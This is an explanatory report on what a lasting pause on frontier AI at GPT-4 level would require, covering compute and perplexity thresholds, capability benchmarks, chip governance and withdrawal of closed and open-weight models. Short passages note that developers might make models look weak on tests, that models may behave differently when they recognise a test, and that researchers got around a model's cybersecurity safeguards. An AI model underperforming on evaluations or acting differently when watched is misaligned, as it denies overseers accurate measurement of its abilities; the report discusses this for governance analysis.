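# Stopping AI at GPT-4 level: what a lasting pause on frontier development would require

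## The 2023 call to stop at GPT-4, and where AI stands now

A pause on AI development is a halt to training AI systems above a stated limit, for a fixed or open-ended time. The best-known call for one came on 22 March 2023, eight days after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. (A language model is a program that produces text, code or analysis in reply to a request.) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

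During the six-month pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, liability rules, auditing and a way to track large pools of computing power. In its companion *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months. The proposed pause left existing products and most AI research alone, since only a very small number of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. The institute answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run was a good proxy, so the pause could apply above some threshold.

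Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

The frontier still barely moved for a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, finds that GPT-4 topped its capability index for roughly a year after release. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, then passed it by a third of a point. A six-month halt could therefore have had little visible effect on the products of 2023, though it might have delayed the training behind those of 2024.

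Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers found nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and developers who ignored the pause would gain on those who kept it. Some participants preferred to wait until just before dangerous systems arrived, then use whatever lead the safer developers had for safety research. Others wanted a halt until a regulator was in place, or one lasting decades. Nora Belrose opposed all these proposals. She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear, the least cautious researchers would leave, and developers would evade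 the definition of a "frontier" model. There was more agreement on what a working pause would need: a ban on training above some threshold, such as the compute used for GPT-4, domestic surveillance of high-performance chips, and export bans against countries that did not join.

### How a model is made and run

A language model consists of billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, called parameters. They determine how the program predicts the next piece of text from the text it receives. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), and it gives the model its basic capabilities.

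Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The total for a model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would thus take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary computers would take far too long to do this. An H100, the Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, performs at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs achieve well under half of that. At 40 per cent of the maximum, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Computing clusters of this size are few, expensive and physical, which is why most pause proposals start from compute and chips.

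Capability also comes from post-training and inference. In post-training, the developer trains the finished base model further at much lower cost, for instance by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This method produced the "reasoning models" of late 2024 and after, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. Inference means running a trained model. Every answer takes some computation, and with reasoning models the user can often get a better answer by paying for more computation. A limit on the size of the first large training run does not restrict post-training or inference.

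A finished model is a file of parameters. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which it can later switch off. It can also publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

### The distance since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, so that one can compare models released years apart. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the record-holders in the table that Epoch AI keeps:

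| Model | Developer | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed point |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

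By June 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 36 points above GPT-4's, and newer models have come out since. Nearly all of that gain came after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own an abstract number, and scores for older models are imprecise. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points below the March version, so "GPT-4 level" is better understood as a range than as a single score.

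METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reaches roughly half a day, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated a month later, reaches at least 16 hours. The horizons are much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate, about half a minute for GPT-4 and about an hour for Opus 4.6.

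The newest estimates are the least reliable. METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and it does not measure every model. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When it enlarged its task set in January, METR (2026) cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Changing the tasks therefore shifted the ratio between old and new models by a factor of between two and four. Even so, such revisions are far too small to close the gap between minutes and a working day.

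Stronger models have not always needed larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and places it just under 150 on the index, level with GPT-5. Epoch rates the compute estimate as likely rather than certain. If it is right, a model more than 20 points above GPT-4 was trained with slightly less than the 10²⁵ FLOP that several proposals use to mark GPT-4's level.

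### Three versions of the scenario

"Stop at GPT-4" can now mean three different undertakings, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

A 2023 freeze would have extended the pause that the letter's signatories asked for from months to years. GPT-4 was the frontier, so no released model exceeded the limit and no one would have had to give anything up. Only a handful of companies could have exceeded it. A 2023 freeze is no longer possible, but it was technically the easiest case, so if a condition would have been hard to meet even then, there is particular reason to doubt that it can be met now.

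Returning to GPT-4 level today would mean rolling AI back, because Epoch's table lists well over a hundred models and versions that score above GPT-4. Some are small, such as Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that Google released in March 2025, which scores 130.8. Authorities would have to withdraw products that people and firms rely on, and they could not retrieve the published files of open-weight models. Early on, David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised to meet a "non-trivial group" that wanted to take AI back to before GPT-4 on safety grounds.

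A freeze at today's frontier would stop the training of stronger models but leave existing ones in use, so no one would lose a product. However, whatever dangers the present models carry would remain, and developers behind the leaders could keep improving their models until they reached the limit. That limit would need a new definition, because the demand would refer to GPT-4 in name only.

### Who asks for what in late 2026

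PauseAI (2024), an activist organisation, still uses GPT-4 as its limit. It wants no training of more powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control, or ever, if that proves impossible. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Any one of these is enough, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would count because of its capabilities, even though Epoch estimates that its training compute was below the threshold. PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once, but it does not expect them to hold back for long alone. It therefore proposes a treaty among all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve new releases, as well as training runs for models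 above a much lower size, for example a billion parameters. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. Because training gets cheaper every year, PauseAI would also consider limits on publishing efficient algorithms and on improving hardware. The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and has no rule for recalling models that already exceed the limit.

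Two bills in the US Congress use a similar number. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced them to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they would also pause systems above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running. Both bills are in committee. *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) argues for a pause aimed at chips. The French group Pause IA called a march for 14 November from the American to the Chinese embassy in Paris to demand a treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*).

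More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts have called for an immediate global moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of "frontier AI". This goes further than a pause on training because it would also stop deployment. Their statement of 29 September, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), defines frontier AI by a model's potential for severe or widespread harm, without a numerical threshold. The signatories would lift the moratorium once five conditions hold, including independent certification and a ban on capabilities that no one can reliably control.

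The heads of the leading companies prefer pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The position of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is closer to a freeze at today's frontier. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he proposes common limits that no developer would cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. He did not name a starting level or a date.

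The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in September the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries called for international oversight and verification without explicitly asking for a slowdown, and that neither the United States nor China joined them. President Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. According to Landes, his administration treats advanced AI as part of a strategic competition with China and relies on voluntary commitments.

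For a pause in any of its three versions to last for years, these conditions would have to hold:

- Governments can define a limit that inspectors can measure and developers cannot easily evade.
- They find an answer for models already above the limit, including open-weight copies beyond recall.
- The limit keeps its force while algorithmic progress lowers the compute a given capability needs.
- States control the production of AI chips and know where the existing stock is.
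- Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run early enough for others to respond.
- Rival states, the United States and China above all, gain more from staying in than from a breakout.
- Law binds companies whose income depends on stronger models.
- Those who bear the costs go on accepting them.
- The parties agree on how the pause ends, and can end it without a sudden jump in capability.

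## How a limit at GPT-4 level could be defined

"GPT-4 level" describes what a model can do, which nobody can observe until the model exists. A government that wants to prevent such a model needs a measurable proxy that developers can apply to their plans and inspectors can check. Pacing needs one too, because it delays the development of AIs "above a specified capability level" (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). There are five main candidates for this proxy.

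| Stand-in | What it measures | When a value is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total operations spent on training a model | Before training, from the developer's plan | The developer, the data-centre operator, inspectors with chip records |
| Cluster size | Operations that a group of linked chips can perform each second | Before training | Anyone who can count the chips |
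| Prediction error | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | During training | The developer, or outsiders who have both the model and the test text |
| Capability scores | Success on a fixed set of tasks | After training, or on unfinished versions | Independent evaluators with access to the model |
| Time to danger | How long a rival would need to get from the limit to a dangerous system | Only as a forecast | Nobody directly |

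### Training compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) makes compute the main trigger for a pause. Compute can be measured without relying on judgement, and a regulator can act on it before a model develops abilities that no one foresaw. Developers must also decide roughly how big a large training run will be in advance, because they have to reserve the chips.

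OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, and the usual figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate by Epoch AI. If it is right, the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in PauseAI's proposal is about half of what was used to train GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself would exceed it.

A larger difficulty is that compute and capability come apart. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented case. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The rule of thumb for pretraining then gives:

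6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's chip records are consistent with its total. The company reports 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the total operations by the chip-seconds gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is about a third of the chip's maximum and a normal rate for a training run. An inspector could use the same comparison to test a developer's declaration.

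V3 was nevertheless stronger than GPT-4. DeepSeek compared it with GPT-4o, a successor that OpenAI released in May 2024. V3 answered 59 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 50 per cent for GPT-4o, and solved 90 per cent of competition mathematics problems, against 75 per cent. GPT-4o did clearly better on short factual questions. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but they compare V3 with a better model than the original GPT-4, so the conclusion does not depend on a narrow margin.

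A ceiling at GPT-4's compute would therefore have permitted DeepSeek-V3, a model well above GPT-4's capability, and even a training run six times as large as V3's. To exclude V3, a regulator would have had to set the ceiling below 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 and lower it since, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. This weakness would have mattered less at the start of a 2023 freeze, when DeepSeek had not yet developed the methods behind V3.

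A model's compute total also depends on which parameters and operations the rule counts. If a law counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, the same formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Unless the rule includes them, the operations used for the large model do not count toward the small model's total.

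### Gains after the first run

DeepSeek then showed how much capability post-training can add to the same base model. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by training the V3 base model on problems with checkable answers. During this training, the model's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero and the finished product, R1, used about 147,000 chip-hours together, compared with 2.8 million for the whole of V3.

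Using more computation at inference improved results further without any training. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 71 to 87 per cent with the same parameters.

A law can count post-training towards the total, but that would have added only about 5 per cent to V3's chip-hours and left R1 far below any threshold now in use. A training total cannot include inference, because the amount depends on how each user runs the finished model. A company that sells access to its model could limit how long the model reasons, but nobody could enforce such a limit on people who run an open-weight model on their own chips.

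### Compute thresholds already in law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have adopted compute thresholds, but for a different purpose.

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework |
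| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Under these laws, a developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4's training compute was twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American ones, so a company could train another model of that size in California without triggering the state law's duties. DeepSeek-V3 is below all three thresholds. The Sanders and Casar bills would instead ban training above 10²⁵ operations.

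The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model on other grounds. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can change the number by delegated act, without full approval from Parliament. A pause authority would need a similar power, but it would be much more contested, because lowering a cap would make planned models illegal, while lowering the European threshold adds paperwork and testing.

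### Cluster size

A regulator could limit the speed of the computing cluster instead of the number of operations in a training run. Speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or operations per second, and a common figure is 10²⁰ FLOPS, about 100,000 H100s. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required owners to report clusters above that size.

A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOPS is far too high for a limit at GPT-4 level. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁵ operations in about three days and could repeat GPT-4's training in six. A smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to take a full year, the cluster could have no more than about 800 H100s, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A run of V3's size would need only about 260 H100s for a year.

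A cap of 800 chips would also affect companies that don't train models, because running a popular service takes far more than 800 of the same chips. The cap would therefore conflict with most pause proposals, which promise to leave existing products in use. Regulators could avoid this only by distinguishing training from inference inside a data centre, or by restricting the links between chips so that large numbers of them cannot be used together for one training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered adding memory speed and the bandwidth of those links to the definition, since both affect what a cluster can train. They concluded that these measures vary too much to serve as a clear trigger and are better suited to secondary checks.

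### Capability scores

Tests measure capability directly, so they are the natural way to catch a small but strong model. But by the time an evaluator has a score, the developer already has the model, and someone could already be using or stealing it. Testing unfinished versions during training reduces this problem, though it does not measure what later post-training will add.

The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 spans nine points, so a rule forbidding anything "above GPT-4" would leave models across a wide range of scores in dispute. Scores for newer models are somewhat more precise, but Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, still spans six points. That is about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and a freeze at today's frontier would have to allow that much progress or settle disputes over it.

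A model also has no single score, because the result depends on how much computation the evaluator pays for. METR (2026) describes the common remedy of raising spending until the score levels off and reporting that score. If the score never levels off, this method gives no well-defined answer. METR also describes an alternative, which is to set a target score and report the lowest spending at which the model reaches it. A law could use this by forbidding, for instance, models that reach a given score for less than a given sum per task. Legislators would then have to choose both the score and the sum, and the ban would cover more models every year as chips became cheaper.

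Who does the testing matters as much as the test. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, at which AI would speed up the company's progress fivefold for several months. It argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold applied, that OpenAI certifies the result itself, and that the rules define neither the unit of progress nor the length of "several months". It proposes halting development when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. That would settle who decides, but measurement would still be a problem, because two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. Those tasks can easily measure GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes, so in this respect a limit at GPT-4 level is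 simpler to test than one ahead of today's frontier.

Developers under a cap would also have a reason to make their models look weak, for example by testing them with poor instructions. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Al Ramiah and colleagues object more fundamentally to using tests as the main trigger, because evaluators can only look for dangers they have thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead use broad tests to adjust the compute threshold, with the authority lowering it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors. Under that procedure, DeepSeek-V3 would have prompted a lower limit in December 2024, after its parameters were public.

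### Prediction error

The common limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed would rest partly on a measure that lies between compute and capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts the next token of text outside its training data. The figures he gives are log-perplexities:

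log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. The last column below converts the scores into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
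|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Small differences on this scale go with large differences in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear at 0.70. Developers would also decide in advance what they must achieve before anyone crosses the first limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to Reuters, Altman backed the proposal.

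Developers track perplexity throughout training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. They can also forecast it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error on the company's internal code by fitting a curve to the results of smaller runs, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could ask for such a forecast before approving a run. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers it much better than compute alone, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

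Comparing models from different companies is harder because OpenAI's test text is its own internal code, and rivals train on different mixtures of data. They also cut text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Dividing the total error by bytes of text rather than tokens would remove that distortion. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible when a rival cooperates. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819. An inspectorate would need a common test set that stayed secret, since a developer that trained on the text would get a misleading score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who point out that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

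Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Pachocki himself lists this weakness, and it is decisive for a limit at GPT-4 level. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, yet GPT-5.2 Pro is 29 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of that progress. The similarity in perplexity may partly be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer in 2024 and the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely. Even so, the record suggests that a freeze at today's perplexity would leave developers years of improvement through post-training and reasoning.

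Pachocki also acknowledges that the scale has an unknown floor. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. As models approach the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit set near the floor would need more precision than one at 0.91.

### A limit relative to people

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called more generally for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They name perplexity,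 alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds.

However, perplexity cannot measure how far a model is from human ability. In experiments that Buck Shlegeris and colleagues published in 2022, people predicted the next token worse than even small language models of the time, so models were already ahead on that measure before GPT-4 existed. The comparison with people would have to come from the other evaluations, which OpenAI has not specified. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". The proposal includes no number or date. It would let development continue past each threshold once safeguards were in place, so it would pace development, with possible stops, and would not bring any model back to GPT-4 level.

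### Time to danger

A limit can also be defined by working backwards from a danger. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted centrifuges and enriched uranium to keep the country's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, to at least a year. The equivalent for AI would be to choose a dangerous capability, such as fully automated AI research or effective help with a biological weapon, and estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach it from the best permitted model. The limit would be set where that time is long enough for other states to detect the attempt and respond.

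This makes capability and chips partly interchangeable. A rule that permits a stronger model but allows each party half as many chips might leave the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and the full number. The limit might also have to be well below the level at which models become dangerous, because if AI helps to build its successors, progress speeds up as models approach that level.

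The weakness of using breakout time is that it has to be forecast. The Iran negotiators could calculate theirs from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, but there is no comparable formula for AI progress. Negotiators could allow for this by aiming for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, so that a serious error would still leave one year. The time the original research took is a poor guide to the estimate, because a rival would not have to repeat that research. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips, and its method is now public.

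Published models also restrict how low a useful limit can be, because a cheating state can start from the strongest open-weight model it has kept, whatever level the treaty names. A freeze at GPT-4 level in 2023 would have kept every party at or below that level. Today a cheating state could start from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is level with GPT-5, so a return to GPT-4 level would add little to the breakout time unless the parties also cut the number of chips available. They would have to cut it again whenever someone leaked a better training method or a stronger model.

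## What to do about models already stronger than GPT-4

A ban on training models stronger than GPT-4 would leave existing stronger models in use. Anthropic could keep selling Claude Fable 5, for example, even though Google could no longer train a model like Gemma 3, which is far weaker. The ban would also protect companies already past the limit from new competitors. Returning to GPT-4 level therefore also requires withdrawing existing systems, and how far governments could do that depends mainly on who holds the model weights.

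### How many models exceed the limit

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4. The count dates from mid-2025, so today's number is higher. It is also partly inferred, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. It then searched public test results for other models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. An authority listing models to withdraw would have to make similar guesses unless it had the power to demand training records.

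A limit defined by capability would cover far more models, well over a hundred by Epoch AI's index, and many of them would not appear on the first list. The difference is greatest among open-weight models. These figures come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI published in May 2026, which puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.0 and the June 2023 version at 121.8:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
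|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 122.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Of these six models, only Llama 3.1-405B was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Withdrawing models above that threshold would therefore remove a model from 2024 and leave Kimi K2.5, which scores 19 points higher. To bring AI back to GPT-4 level, the list of models to withdraw would have to be based on capability scores, which are open to disputes over measurement.

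The table also gives a rough date for when open-weight models passed GPT-4. One had passed the June version by April 2024, and one had passed the March version by July 2024. The 90 per cent intervals for these models overlap with GPT-4's, so the true date could be some months earlier or later. By January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was clearly ahead, because its whole interval lies above GPT-4's.

### Switching off a closed model

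Withdrawing a model is technically simple when a company keeps it on its own servers. The United States did this in June 2026 with the strongest model then on public sale.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day because it could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores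 Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

Access came back in stages. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

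To get the model released, Anthropic added a classifier instead of retraining the model. The classifier is a separate AI system that looks for prompts linked to the reported technique, blocks them and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic claims that this stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also promised the government access to future models before their release. Gold's (2026) *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* reports that, around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

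The episode shows that one government can use its existing powers to have a leading model switched off within hours. It is weaker evidence that providers could return to GPT-4 level. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and every other Anthropic model stayed available. The predecessor of the model that took over the blocked requests, Opus 4.7, scores 156 on Epoch AI's index. A return to GPT-4 level would remove those fallback models too, along with most of what the companies sell. Providers would have to replace them with something permitted, perhaps GPT-4 itself or a small modern model that scores no higher.

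Anthropic also objected that the order had singled out one model for an ability that others shared. By its own tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities and produce similar demonstration attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, suspending Fable 5 removed little of the ability that worried the government, and an effective withdrawal would have to cover every model of similar strength at once. The Chinese government would have to act on Chinese models.

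A suspension also leaves the model's parameters in storage. Anthropic needed only a day to restore Fable 5 once the controls ended. Such quick reversal makes a suspension easy to accept as a temporary measure, but a lasting withdrawal would require either deleting the parameters or keeping them where neither the company nor a thief could run the model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A government could not shut down an open-weight model by switching off a single provider's servers. Some companies do run these models for paying customers. For example, Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, through Together. A government could order such hosts to stop and download sites to remove the files. That would end the most convenient kinds of access, but anyone who had already saved a copy would still have it.

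How much such a person can do with the copy depends on their hardware, especially its memory, because a chip runs a model quickly only if the parameters fit into its memory. Engineers often compress parameters to one byte each. At that size, GPT-4 would need about 1.8 terabytes, the memory of about 23 H100s, if the common estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters is right. DeepSeek-V3 would need about nine H100s. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, would need 27 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes.

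In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then priced at under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. GPT-4 was more than two years old by then. Gemma 3 answered 43 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 31 per cent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also scored higher on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, with a rating of 1,363 to GPT-4's 1,275.

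Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Phi-4, a possible example, answered 57.5 per cent of the science questions correctly, almost twice GPT-4's share, but its LMArena rating was slightly lower than GPT-4's. Gemma 3 beat GPT-4 on both measures, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole result. A GPT-4-class model can now run on a home computer, without an internet connection or a data centre that anyone could inspect.

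The strongest open-weight models are much further above the limit. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers nevertheless used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. A similar worry led to the suspension of Fable 5, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3.

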